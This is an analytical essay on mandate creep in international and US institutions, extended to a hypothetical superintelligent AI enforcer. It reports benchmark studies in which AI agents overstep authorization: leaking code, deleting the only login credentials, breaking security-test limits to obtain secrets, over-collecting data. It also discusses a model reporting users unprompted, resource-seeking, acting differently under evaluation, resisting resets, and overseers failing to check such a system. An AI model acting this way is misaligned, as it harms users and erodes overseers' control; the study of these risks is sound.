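| Organisations | 32 | 44 |
| Average policy areas added by 2010 | 6.2 | About 1 |
| Average added per year | 0.185 | 0.022 |

At those rates, a general-purpose organisation takes on a new policy area about every five years, and a task-specific one about every 45. Hooghe and colleagues warn against concluding that narrow mandates simply cause slower expansion, because founders who want an organisation to grow give it open-ended aims, while others are more careful. A narrow mandate may therefore partly reflect governments' intention to keep the organisation narrow, and it might limit expansion less if those governments changed their minds.

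The count also doesn't measure mandate creep, because it includes areas that members added by formal amendment and misses growth within a single area, such as the widening of the Security Council's idea of a threat. The Loop's *When international organisations grow, power spreads* reports that 98 regional organisations took on more policy areas between 1945 and 2016, and that power inside them became less concentrated as they did so. It has the same limitation, because it measures treaties.

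Organisations' policy areas seem to change much more when measured by job advertisements, which reflect their actual work more closely than formal measures do. By formal measures, the World Health Organization's policy areas have barely changed in decades, yet it now campaigns for climate finance. Liu estimates that only about 60 per cent of the IAEA's staff work concerns energy, with much of the rest in health, farming and the environment. But that figure makes the agency look broader than it is. Its founding statute also covers promoting nuclear technology for health and prosperity, so breeding better crops with radiation is within its mandate.

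Organisations also lose powers and close, so endless growth is not the norm. Lenz (2018), in *Scale, Community and the Design of International Organisations*, reports that around four in five changed their structure of authority between 1950 and 2010, counting changes in either direction. Dijkstra et al. (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, cite a widely used dataset in which 200 of the 534 international organisations created since 1815 have been terminated.

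Expansion is therefore common among organisations with open-ended aims and, formally, fairly rare among those with one job. None of these datasets separates growth the members approved from growth they did not, so the base rate for creep itself is unknown.

### Repair or creep?

Some mandates are too narrow for their purpose, though complaints about creep tend to assume that the original limits were right. Inspectors who check only declared uranium will not find a secret bomb programme. When Congress could not regulate factories, it could not stop states that allowed child labour from undercutting states that banned it. Defenders of expansion say that it corrects the mandate in such cases.

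Strictly speaking, a change can be both repair and creep, since creep concerns whether a formal decision came first and repair concerns whether the body needed the power. The EU's Article 352 tries to keep repair from becoming creep by letting the Union fill gaps in its powers only if every government agrees. Where a mandate has no such clause, four questions can help to identify a genuine repair:

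1. Did the principals themselves state the purpose that the new power serves?
2. Has the existing mandate already failed to achieve that purpose?
3. Did the principals overlook the missing power, as opposed to considering it and declining to grant it?
4. Does the new power go only as far as the failure requires?

The IAEA's search for undeclared nuclear work passes fairly easily, and the agency also asked for consent. The CDC's eviction ban fails the third question because Congress had let its own ban lapse. The Strasbourg court's climate duty also fails it, because governments had repeatedly declined to add environmental rights to the Convention.

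The test has several weak points. If the purpose is defined as broadly as "peace" or "prosperity", some failure can always be found to justify a new power. The second question requires waiting for something to go wrong, which is much less tolerable with nuclear weapons than with wheat prices. Under the third, a minority's refusal can count as a decision by the principals, as with the child labour amendment, which failed even though most states ratified it. And if the expanding body answers the questions itself, it is again deciding the limits of its own powers.

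The ban on segregation at Ollie's Barbecue is the hardest case for the test. It does badly as a use of the commerce power, because nobody gave Congress that power in order to end racial discrimination, but much better as a way of carrying out the Fourteenth Amendment's promise of equal protection. The answer therefore depends on which part of the mandate one starts from. More importantly, the test measures loyalty to the principals, who may have left people out. Enslaved Americans had no say in the Constitution of 1789, so their descendants have little reason to accept a limit just because the framers agreed on it.

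## Do present AI systems stay within the authority they are given?

People already delegate limited tasks to AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email, files and a web browser. The user is the principal, and a sentence or two of instructions is the mandate. In 2026 four research groups tested whether agents keep to such mandates, and all four found that they often don't.

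The groups looked for out-of-authorization actions, acts that the user's instructions did not permit, whether or not they caused harm. If a user asks which emails would be safe to delete and the agent deletes a few, it has overstepped, even if the emails were junk.

### Errands that go too far

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, used 44 documented cases of agents going beyond their instructions to build AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks in ten fields, from travel to health care. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent may read the forum but not post there from the user's account. In one run, it published sensitive code in a forum reply, then gave the user the right fix.

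The test software does not block the forbidden action, and the agent can always finish the task without it. The agent can also ask the user questions. Another AI plays the user and rejects any improper proposal.

The group tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3. Each model ran at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of them. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6 per cent for the worst. Extra reasoning made almost no difference overall.

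On 87 matched pairs of tasks, the agents overstepped their authority more often under everyday pressures with no attacker (23.5 per cent of runs) than when a malicious message commanded the forbidden action or misrepresented what the user allowed (17.6 per cent). Developers train models to resist planted commands, which may explain part of the gap. Agents overstepped in 17.9 per cent of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8 per cent when it would not, a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

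Zhang and colleagues tested agents on tasks built from known failures, with pressure added to each. Their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep its authority in one is therefore too strong, since most tasks users delegate are probably easier. However, they counted only the forbidden actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others.

### Do more capable agents overstep more?

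*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that they do. Its Authorization Drift Benchmark has 648 tasks, each with a permitted but laborious route and a tempting shortcut. For example, an agent that has to draft a follow-up email from a contact record might also search a manager's mailbox for background. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 Qwen, Llama, Mistral and MiniMax models, but none from OpenAI or Google.

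Six models completed at least 90 per cent of their runs and overstepped their authority in 43 to 61 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 3 per cent, but it completed just 27 per cent, so it had fewer chances to overstep. The most common fault was collecting more data than the task needed, usually in the first half of a run.

Most of this overstepping seems to have been avoidable. On 86 per cent of the tasks the group analysed, at least one run finished the job within bounds. But when people checked 20 tasks, they found a permitted way to finish only 70 per cent of them.

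The high rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because Cao and colleagues normally kept a task only if agents took a shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs. They call the result a stress test. One of the two models used in those trials, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest rate of all 13 models, an outcome that selecting tasks this way would tend to produce.

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) separates ability from restraint more cleanly. Its 30 tasks come from security testing, in which a client authorizes someone to attack its systems within agreed limits. In every task, the agent can reach the goal only by breaking those limits. In one, it must check whether an ordinary helpdesk account can read a restricted ticket, without changing who owns any ticket. An internal page would let the agent break that rule by assigning the ticket to itself, and then read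 the secret code inside.

Eight models each attempted the tasks without limits, to measure their ability, and then with limits. The permitted methods can't produce the code when the limits apply, so an agent should try them and then give up. An agent that returns the code must have broken the limits.

| Model | Reached the goal when unrestricted (%) | Stayed within the limits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1 | 70.0 |
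| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 67.8 | 42.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4 | 55.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.4 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4 | 60.6 |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2 | 86.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2 | 75.6 |

The returned codes proved 227 violations, and an AI judge found 331 more in the other runs. A human expert checked a sample and found that the judge had missed no violations but had wrongly flagged some runs, so the models probably behaved slightly better than the table suggests. Caldwell and colleagues call the study a pilot and expect fewer violations where a permitted route to the goal exists.

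The two weakest models, like Llama 4 Maverick, look well behaved partly because they didn't get far with their tasks. Among the strong models, Opus 4.8 was more capable than Sonnet 4.6 but stayed within the limits twice as often. AuthorizationBench showed no correlation between completing tasks and overstepping, though three of its four models completed about 95 per cent of the tasks, which left little variation to study. Capability seems to give an agent more opportunities to overstep without determining whether it takes them.

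### Stating the limits, and asking first

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested whether spelling out what an agent may do helps keep it within those limits. They used four coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer: Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to quickly tidy a folder that contained some rubbish and the only copy of the login details for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted the login details.

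The group ran Claude Code on 76 scenarios with each of three models, once with a paragraph stating what the user had consented to and once with only that paragraph removed. Removing it raised the rate of overstepping from 3.9 to 15.8 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 3.9 to 21.1 per cent with MiniMax-M2.7, and from zero to 17.1 per cent with GLM-4.6. The effect may be smaller in general. In a larger set of scenarios that also varied in other ways, it was only 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6, and the group reports this check for no other model.

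ScopeBench shows that a stated limit can do little to restrain an agent when it blocks the agent's goal. Every agent had the limits in writing, but the models broke them in 13 to 66 per cent of runs. A formal brief with numbered rules worked no better overall than a casual message. The two studies used different tasks and mostly different models, but together they suggest that explicit limits are better at preventing misunderstandings than at stopping agents from overstepping to reach a goal.

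Having agents ask the user looks more promising. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 per cent of scenarios inside Claude Code but in only 1.1 per cent inside OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues. Qu and colleagues found that the choice of agent software mattered more than the choice of model. In AuthorizationBench, agents overstepped in 14.0 per cent of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6 per cent of the others. The AuthorizationBench result is only an association, since a cautious agent may be more likely both to ask and to hold back. The simulated user also never gave in, whereas a real one might be busy or might agree without thinking it through.

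### One rule, five readings

In these tests the researchers had already decided what each instruction permitted. A longer mandate will contain words whose application nobody has settled, and models may then disagree about what the same rule requires. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 that it was operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety.

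To measure disagreement, the group asked several judges whether a chatbot's reply complied with a rule, and calculated the Shannon entropy of their answers:

*D* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Here *p* is the share of judges who gave each answer. If all five judges agree, *D* is 0. A split of four to one gives about 0.72, and three to two gives about 0.97.

Five openly available models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged 1,000 real conversations against 56 rules adapted from the principles that Anthropic uses to train its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model dissented in more than 85 per cent of them.

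When a broad and a narrow reading of a rule led to opposite verdicts, all five models, given no guidance, tended to give the verdict that matched the broad reading. For the rule "minimize existential risks for humanity", they did so in every case. A guardian AI's mandate would contain similar rules.

He and colleagues then tried two remedies on the rules that caused the most disagreement. First, they told the five models how to interpret a rule, using 12 strategies borrowed from how courts read statutes, such as keeping to the text or following the purpose. Across 5,000 conversations, the models disagreed the most, or close to it, when they had no such instruction. The strategies that reduced disagreement varied by rule.

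The second remedy was to have another AI rewrite five rules. This time a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, judged every conversation 12 times, once with each strategy. Average entropy for the rule "minimize overall threats to humanity" fell from 0.413 to 0.033 when the text became "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". The other four rules improved by similar amounts. Most people who checked the new versions saw no substantial change in meaning.

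These results are less impressive than they look. The new rule about threats is hardly clearer to a human reader, so it may be clearer only to the one model that judged it. Low entropy also shows only that the judges agree, and they will agree about a rule so lenient that everything complies with it. The original torture rule required a reply to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the new one only forbids promoting or condoning it. A soup recipe plainly satisfies the new rule, but it is debatable whether it satisfies the original. Some of the gain in clarity therefore probably came from making the rules less demanding.

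### A judge that made no mistakes

Two experiments by the Chicago law professor Eric Posner and his colleague Shivam Saran seem to suggest the opposite. In *Judge AI* (2025), they gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier study. They varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as law students had done. Changing its instructions did not make it behave like the judges.

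Their later experiment posed a more technical question about which state's law applies to a claim over a car collision. The collision happened in Kansas or Nebraska, and the case was heard in Wyoming or South Dakota. GPT-5 chose the legally correct answer every time, while the 61 federal judges who had faced the same problem did so 52 per cent of the time, close to chance. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on Posner's April 2026 lecture, likewise describes the AI models as completely consistent and free of mistakes.

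Some of the judges' departures may not have been errors, because in one version of the problem the law was a flexible standard, which leaves a judge some discretion. Posner himself doubts that perfect rule-following makes a good judge, and asked his audience whether they would want law students on the bench.

### How models can be reliable and still disagree

Posner and Saran's question about the car accident had an answer that lawyers could look up, and they counted how often GPT-5 reached it. By contrast, nobody has settled what it means for a chatbot's reply to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit. The study by He and colleagues also concentrated on the rules that divided its models most. GPT-5 is stronger than any of the five models in that study, which may explain part of the contrast, but even a stronger model cannot find an answer that the rules' drafters never chose.

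A model's judgments can also be consistent but differ from those of other models. If one model always interpreted "threat" broadly and another always interpreted it narrowly, each would look reliable when tested alone, but they would give a guardian AI very different mandates. Consistency therefore doesn't show that a model is restrained, since an enforcer could consistently expand its work.

An agent that judges a rule correctly may still not follow it. In 46 ScopeBench runs, the agent obtained the secret code by a forbidden act and then did not hand it in. Caldwell and colleagues report that agents often noticed they had gone out of bounds and looked for a permitted route, but only after the violation. In the car accident case, GPT-5 only had to say what the law required, whereas an agent in the middle of a task also has a goal to reach.

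### Minutes instead of years

Mandate creep usually builds up over years, and none of these experiments could detect such slow growth. AuthorizationBench stops each run after five minutes and ScopeBench after an hour, and every run starts afresh. An agent therefore cannot cite last month's actions as a precedent, and the user has no time to get used to small oversteps and stop objecting. In the earlier example, the guardian's job grew to include inspecting parcels because no government objected for ten years.

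The agents also had very little power. They could misuse a mailbox or wreck a database, but not rewrite their own instructions or stop the user from dismissing them. Each served one user whose wishes the researchers had fixed in advance, whereas the founders of a guardian AI would disagree with one another and change their minds. The percentages will soon be out of date as companies release new models.

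A closer test would give an agent a fixed mandate and a memory of its own rulings, and run it for months among users who keep asking it to do a little more. Researchers could then give it its first cases again and see whether it claimed more authority than before. They could do this with present models, but they could not safely give the agent real power over the people who set its mandate, which existing tests also lack.

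## Which causes of expansion would act on an AI enforcer?

The causes that made human mandates grow are better evidence about an AI enforcer that might work for a century than short experiments on present agents. Most of those causes lie in a mandate's wording or in the people who wrote it, so they would also act on an AI. A few depend on officials being human, and an AI would add some new pressures.

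### Three routes out of a fixed mandate

Rost imagines a superintelligent authority whose constitution confines it to one domain, such as checking that states comply with a treaty. Lower levels of government keep everything else, and they must renew the arrangement periodically. He expects its scope to grow anyway, by three routes, even if the system tries to follow its mandate:

1. Legislatures see the system do its first job well and rationally give it another. Each transfer is lawful, but together they leave the legislatures with less and less to decide.
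2. A pandemic, financial collapse or military threat creates pressure for the system to act beyond its mandate. Because it is so capable, the action probably works, and governments then approve it afterwards.
3. The boundaries between fields are unclear. A system that can see how one field affects another has a reason to extend its work in the name of coordination.

Subsidiarity lets a higher level act only where lower levels fall short. Rost points out that every government falls short at almost everything compared with a superintelligence, so the principle would do little to limit an AI enforcer's expansion.

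When legislatures hand over tasks, the expansion comes from the principals' demand. This is not mandate creep in the sense used here, because the formal decision comes first. The demand would probably be stronger with an AI, since governments have often been disappointed by the UN and would have less reason to be disappointed by a superintelligence. They might also find the AI's record hard to judge, because it could anticipate and shape the measures people use to assess it.

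However, people often refuse help from a more competent outsider. Denmark did not want the EU supervising its wages, even though the directive would have changed little there. Rost agrees that communities may reasonably prefer to govern themselves even when an outsider would govern them better. That preference has protected states best when each state could refuse individually, as with the nuclear inspectors' Additional Protocol.

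Crises would also push an AI enforcer to expand, much as they push human institutions, because the pressure comes mostly from frightened governments. Governments hardly protested when the Security Council began to write criminal law for the whole world in 2001. An AI presumably wouldn't panic, and it might prevent many emergencies, but a system with good foresight would also see more of them coming than any government does, and so have more occasions to step in. An enforcer could wait for permission to expand, as the nuclear inspectors did after the shock of Iraq's secret programme. But in a fast epidemic, the damage might be done before the major powers replied.

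### Literal about rules, generous about goals

A word like "threat" leaves an AI as much room for interpretation as it left the Security Council. Writing the mandate in formal logic would make it precise, but someone would still have to choose between possible translations. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) tested a similar approach by having nine leading models translate ten provisions of EU law into logic, then using software to search for cases on which the translations disagreed. The models split about evenly over whether the EU's AI Act forbids a system that uses biometric data to sort people by race for the police. Legal commentators are also divided over that provision.

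An AI may read its mandate more strictly than a court would. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared three AI models with laypeople and legal professionals over about 50,000 decisions. When told to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, whereas people balanced the two. An enforcer this rigid might refuse a worthy task because it fell outside the mandate, as the founders would want.

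But when the same models were told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. A guardian's mandate would probably state both a purpose and some limits, so the AI's behaviour would depend heavily on which of them it treats as its instruction. He and colleagues also found that models lean towards broad readings. Without guidance, their models' verdicts often agreed best with expansive methods of interpretation. They agreed least with restrictive ones, such as the omitted-case canon, under which a reader adds nothing that the text leaves out.

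These studies used different tasks, and their models are now old. Together, they suggest that an AI may interpret a precise rule literally but a goal broadly. If so, powers defined by a goal would be at least as expansive when held by an AI as they have been when held by the EU. A more capable agent can also trace whatever it has to prevent back to more remote causes.

He and colleagues mention a possible early sign. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for conduct it took to be "egregiously immoral", though the company had not explicitly told it to. The model had in effect taken on a small enforcement job, but nobody has shown that a vague principle caused this.

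### From weapons to published methods

Suppose an enforcer has a single duty, to prevent weapons that could cause mass casualties. In its first year it breaks up two plots, which is plainly its job. It then reasons as follows:

1. Both groups had bought ordinary laboratory equipment. Any one machine is almost certainly harmless, but with so many in use, one of them may well end up making a weapon. The enforcer therefore starts to license every sale. This is the aggregation argument from *Wickard v. Filburn*.
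2. Some people avoid the licences by building machines from common parts, which they learn to do on training courses. The licences won't work unless the enforcer approves the courses too. This is spillover.
3. A published method can teach the same skills as a course. Since the enforcer already approves what instructors teach, it seems inconsistent to ignore what they publish. This is precedent.

The enforcer now decides what scientists may print, although every step served its original duty.

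Aggregation is more persuasive here than it was for wheat. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are a million machines, and that each has an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of being used for a weapon. The chance that at least one is used that way is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent a year. Filburn's wheat mattered only when added to everyone else's, but a single machine in the wrong hands could kill thousands of people.

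A strict reader of the mandate would still reject the general licence. The mandate covers weapons, and a laboratory machine is not a weapon, so the enforcer could seize a machine only on evidence connecting that machine to a plot. If the danger from unlicensed sales is that high, the enforcer can show the founding powers its figures and ask for a wider mandate.

A more generous reading of the mandate might allow licences for equipment with hardly any peaceful use, because preventing a weapon includes preventing people from assembling it. It would still not allow control of the courses. The enforcer wants to control them because they weaken its licences, and a mandate to prevent weapons does not extend to protecting every earlier measure. This limit seems easier to defend because it does not depend on how dangerous a machine must be to need a licence.

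Spillover might be weaker for a superintelligence than for a human agency. Agencies often regulate early because they cannot intervene everywhere at the last moment, whereas a very capable enforcer might wait until somebody starts to build a weapon. But it would then have to watch every laboratory closely, so limiting its power to regulate would require the founders to give it broad power to observe.

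### Would an AI follow its own precedents?

The evidence conflicts on how much precedent affects AI models. Posner and Saran found that it strongly affected GPT-4o in their war crimes case, while Katz and Zamir found that giving models precedents had little effect on the models' answers. Perhaps precedent affects a model's answers when it is part of the law to be applied, but adds little when a rule already seems to settle the case.

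Designers could also have the AI read its mandate afresh each time with no memory of earlier rulings, which is impossible with a court, but other people would still remember those rulings. In the weapons example, firms would have bought licences and universities would have rewritten their courses. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) calls this interpretive lock-in. Once one reading of an ambiguous term is in general use, people build routines around it and the question becomes hard to reopen.

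Courts can slow this down by deciding a case on narrow grounds, or by declining to decide it until the wider argument has matured. An AI could learn the same habits, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that the way developers train and deploy language models pushes them towards a single confident answer. So precedent would probably still act on an AI enforcer, though more because people had adapted to its earlier rulings than because the AI respected those rulings.

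### How the consensus rule protects a misreading

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes that the system's duties change only by consensus of the world's major powers. This stops any one power from rewriting the mandate, but it also makes the enforcer's interpretation of the mandate hard to correct.

The gridlock interval shows why. Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how strictly the enforcer controls laboratories. Five powers have ideal points of 15, 25, 40, 55 and 80, and they agree on a text that they all understand to mean 25. Some years later the enforcer sincerely concludes that the text requires 60. Four of the five powers want looser control, but the power at 80 prefers 60 to anything lower and blocks any reduction.

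The power at 80 could never have moved the text from 25 to 60 by amendment, because amendments need consensus and the power at 15 would have refused. Once the enforcer has made the same move by interpretation, the consensus rule also stops the powers from undoing it, because the power at 80 would refuse. Any reading from 15 to 80 is equally safe from reversal, including one that is too narrow. If the enforcer settled on 16, the power at 15 would block a return to 25.

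The agency in the earlier model had to work out how far it could go without being reversed. A sincere AI makes no such calculation and does not intend to drift, but its mistakes are just as hard to correct. Adding another major power can only widen the range of actions that would not be reversed, or leave it unchanged.

A sincere enforcer might listen when four powers object, but it would still need to know whose objections count. If one power's complaint is enough, any power can exempt itself from the rules, much as Russia could veto a resolution on its own invasion. Requiring a majority instead would let that majority change the mandate without the consensus the founders required.

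Neyman's panel is a better remedy, because it could overrule a reading without amending the text. A panel simulated by the enforcer would not help, since the powers would then be relying on the enforcer to correct itself.

His other suggestion, that the AI do whatever a fair bargain weighted by power would produce, would let the mandate move as power shifts. The average of the five ideal points, a crude stand-in for that bargain, is 43, well above the 25 they agreed on. If the power at 80 became twice as strong and counted double, the average would rise to about 49, even though the text and everyone's preferences had stayed the same.

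An AI enforcer would also be hard to correct if its overseers couldn't judge its work. Legislators may not follow a central bank's reasoning, but they can still question its governor and choose a successor. Rost argues that with a superintelligence such checks would fail together, because each depends on overseers who can judge the AI's work for themselves. They couldn't safely rely on its explanations either. In the lecture reported by the University of Chicago Law School, Posner warned that the reasons an AI gives may not be what led to its decision. He thinks human judges' stated reasons can mislead too, but people have long experience of how judges behave.

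### No career, but a use for resources

An AI has no salary, career or department to protect, so it would have no reason to look for new work in a quiet year, as a senior official said the IMF's leaders do. This advantage is modest, because an institution's own interests were at most a weak cause of expansion in the cases compared earlier.

The same behaviour could return for a different reason. More computing power, energy and access make nearly any difficult task easier, so an agent may seek them whatever its final goal. AI safety writers call this instrumental convergence. Rost cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the argument and a proof by Turner and colleagues that, under certain conditions, the best strategies tend to gain and keep power. The proof concerns ideal strategies in environments with particular symmetries. It doesn't show that a trained system would behave this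 way, least of all one that sincerely accepts limits on what it may acquire.

Much of the night watchman's motive to expand, however, would come from its mandate. The system has to keep improving itself, and Neyman thinks it might earn the resources for this by taking part in the world economy. A duty to prevent something also has no natural end, since one more data centre might always slightly reduce the chance of missing a plot. An honest enforcer could therefore keep growing to do its task better, rather than to win promotion as an official might.

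Overseers could easily miss this growth. *AI Space Physics* (2026) points out that a system can add tools, privileges and connections without immediately affecting the outside world. If overseers check only the immediate effects of each action, the system looks compliant while its potential influence increases. More resources would make any later mandate creep harder to reverse, though they are not mandate creep in themselves, because the enforcer may claim no new power.

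### Outsiders who supply the facts, or the meaning

An AI enforcer with its own sensors would be much harder to deceive with false accusations than Interpol is, so use by outsiders might be a weaker cause of expansion for an AI. This cause would remain strong if the founders limited surveillance, as Neyman wants.

Outsiders might also try to influence how the AI reads its mandate. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) discusses the concern that lawyers could search for a prompt that produces the answer they want, just as they already pick the most helpful dictionary. Newsom, an American judge, has also raised the possibility that future litigants might corrupt a model's training text. A government could attempt this by publishing, over many years, thousands of documents that describe a neighbour's vaccine research as weapons work. A superintelligence might well see through the attempt,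 but it would have more trouble if the ordinary meaning of "weapon" had really changed by then.

### Tests and resets

Before appointing an AI enforcer, the founding powers could test it on ten thousand invented cases and reject it if it interpreted "weapon" too broadly. No parliament can examine a judge so thoroughly. If the enforcer later began to interpret the word more broadly, the powers could in principle restore the original version, which nobody can do with a court.

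Testing has limits even for an honest system. *Superintelligence and Law* notes that AI agents often know when someone is evaluating them and then act differently. The founders could test only the cases they had thought of. Most importantly, the night watchman is supposed to keep improving itself, so after a few years the system in charge would not be the one that passed. The powers would have to test each successor, and each would be further beyond their understanding.

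A reset would remove any habits the AI had picked up, but it would not undo the world's adjustments to them. If countries had disbanded their own biodefence agencies because the enforcer was doing the work, they would still lack those agencies after the reset. A reset would also modify the system, so the night watchman would have to resist it unless the major powers agreed, and in the example with five powers, the one at 80 would refuse.

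### Speed, and one reading everywhere

The parcel inspections imagined earlier took ten years to become normal, so governments had ten years to object. An AI could start inspecting every parcel on Earth in an afternoon, without the advance notice that American agencies often have to give. *Superintelligence and Law* warns that AI could produce rules faster than people can learn them, and that an enforcer that catches every breach might punish people before they can challenge the rule in court. An AI could also reverse a mistake within hours, but only after somebody with the authority to correct the AI had done so.

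Human institutions also make many of their mistakes in one place at a time. In the home distilling cases, disagreement between two appeals courts helped bring the question to the Supreme Court. A single enforcer would apply one reading of a rule everywhere, so no such disagreement would show that the rule could be read differently. The models tested by He and colleagues disagreed about how to read some rules, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues similarly think agreement might have been more worrying, because it would have made a contestable reading look like the only correct one.

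Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposes enforcement that is about as uniform as it can be, with an unchallengeable enforcer in every inhabited star system. Each would enforce with complete reliability a code that protects property and forbids destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. It would prevent violations, because punishing them afterwards would be impossible. But perfect reliability in carrying out a rule does not settle what counts as property or suffering, and a correction from Earth would take more than four years to reach even the nearest star.

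Uniformity has advantages. Small countries would get the same reading as large ones, which they can't count on from the Security Council, and the enforcer could correct an error everywhere at once. But someone would have to notice the error first, and there would be no second enforcer for comparison.

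## Which safeguards held, and would they hold against an AI?

Most of the bodies described so far worked under several safeguards at once, and some safeguards limited growth much better than others. The table ranks nine of them, roughly from most to least reliable at stopping or reversing growth that the body or its stronger members wanted.

| Safeguard | Record | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
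| Consent to each extension | The IAEA asked countries to accept stronger inspections and did not impose them on those that refused | Governments could say no |
| Outside courts | Judges ended the CDC's eviction ban, but let Congress's commerce power grow for almost sixty years | Judges understood the reasons, and officials obeyed |
| Expiry dates | Three American surveillance powers ended in 2020, after many renewals | Legislators knew how officials used the powers and could manage without them |
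| Separating facts from judgment | The CTBTO would not name the cause of two tremors, but the OPCW began to name culprits | Somebody else could draw the conclusions |
| Dependence on others | Governments nearly blocked the OPCW's new budget, but one government diverted UNSCOM | Many suppliers, and no substitute for what they supplied |
| Express exclusions | The EU cannot set wages, but it can regulate how states set them | Precise words and an outside interpreter |
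| Vetoes | Russia kept climate change off the Security Council's regular agenda, but a veto can also preserve old measures | The expansion needed a vote |
| Complaints | Interpol's commission removed at least 322 notices in 2024, often after the harm | People knew that someone had wronged them |
| Routine inspection | Interpol's reviewers stop many bad requests but miss well-disguised ones | Inspectors had time and their own information |

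Consent ranks first mainly because of one very good case, the IAEA, and the last two safeguards rank close together. Some safeguards also depend on each other. For example, the EU's court could enforce the exclusion of pay only because the states had written it into the treaty.

### Consent, and how easily people give it

The IAEA could not enter a country that refused its stronger inspections, but a guardian AI probably could. If its mandate required each country's consent to any new power, though, a guardian that sincerely followed the mandate would accept a refusal, and a government could refuse without understanding the superintelligence.

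The greater danger is that people will agree too easily. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people limit an AI agent when they can write rules for it in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were part of the assigned task. The other seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions. Yan compared three arrangements:

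- **Approving everything.** 34 people allowed or denied each action.
- **An AI reviewer.** 44 people decided only the ten actions that an AI model referred to them, which included all seven that went too far.
- **Standing rules.** 35 people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

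The standing rules gave the weakest protection. People who had to approve each action blocked 60 per cent of the excessive ones, compared with 54 per cent for people with the AI reviewer and 40 per cent for people with standing rules. After adjustment, the rate for standing rules was 20.1 percentage points lower than for approving each action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap between standing rules and the AI reviewer was not statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

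The rules did little because 114 of the 140 were "ask", which left participants to decide when each action came up. When the assistant then asked, these participants approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead. Participants still reported high control under all three arrangements.

This was a short simulation with no real money or data at stake, and the four categories were coarse. Yan also recruited extra people only for the standing-rules group, although the result was similar without them. The experiment can't show why people with standing rules approved more requests.

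The founders of a guardian AI would have expert advice and far more to lose. But Neyman's panel for doubtful cases is also an "ask" rule, and so is any clause that lets the guardian expand with permission. The IAEA asked each government to accept one package of new powers, and the government could take years to consider it. A guardian that asked for permission a hundred times a day might get much less careful answers.

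### Powers that end unless someone renews them

A sunset clause ends a power on a set day unless the legislature renews it. Lauenroth (2025) argues in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* that this makes a power end, rather than continue, when the legislature does nothing. In 2021 the US House of Representatives voted 268 to 161 to repeal the 2002 authorization for war in Iraq, but the Senate did not vote, so the authorization stayed in force. If it had been about to expire, the Senate's inaction would have ended it. A president could not have saved it with a veto, because there would have been no bill to veto.

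An expiry date could also help correct the misreading that the consensus rule protects. In the earlier example, five powers with ideal points of 15, 25, 40, 55 and 80 agreed to control laboratories at a strictness of 25. The enforcer read the agreement as requiring 60, and the power at 80 blocked any correction. Suppose that the enforcer's authority over laboratories lapses after ten years unless all five powers renew it, and that strictness then falls to 0. The power at 15 would rather let the authority lapse than renew it at 60, or at anything above 30, because 30 is as far from its ideal as 0 is. The other four prefer 30 to 0, so all five can agree on a renewal, but only at 30 or below.

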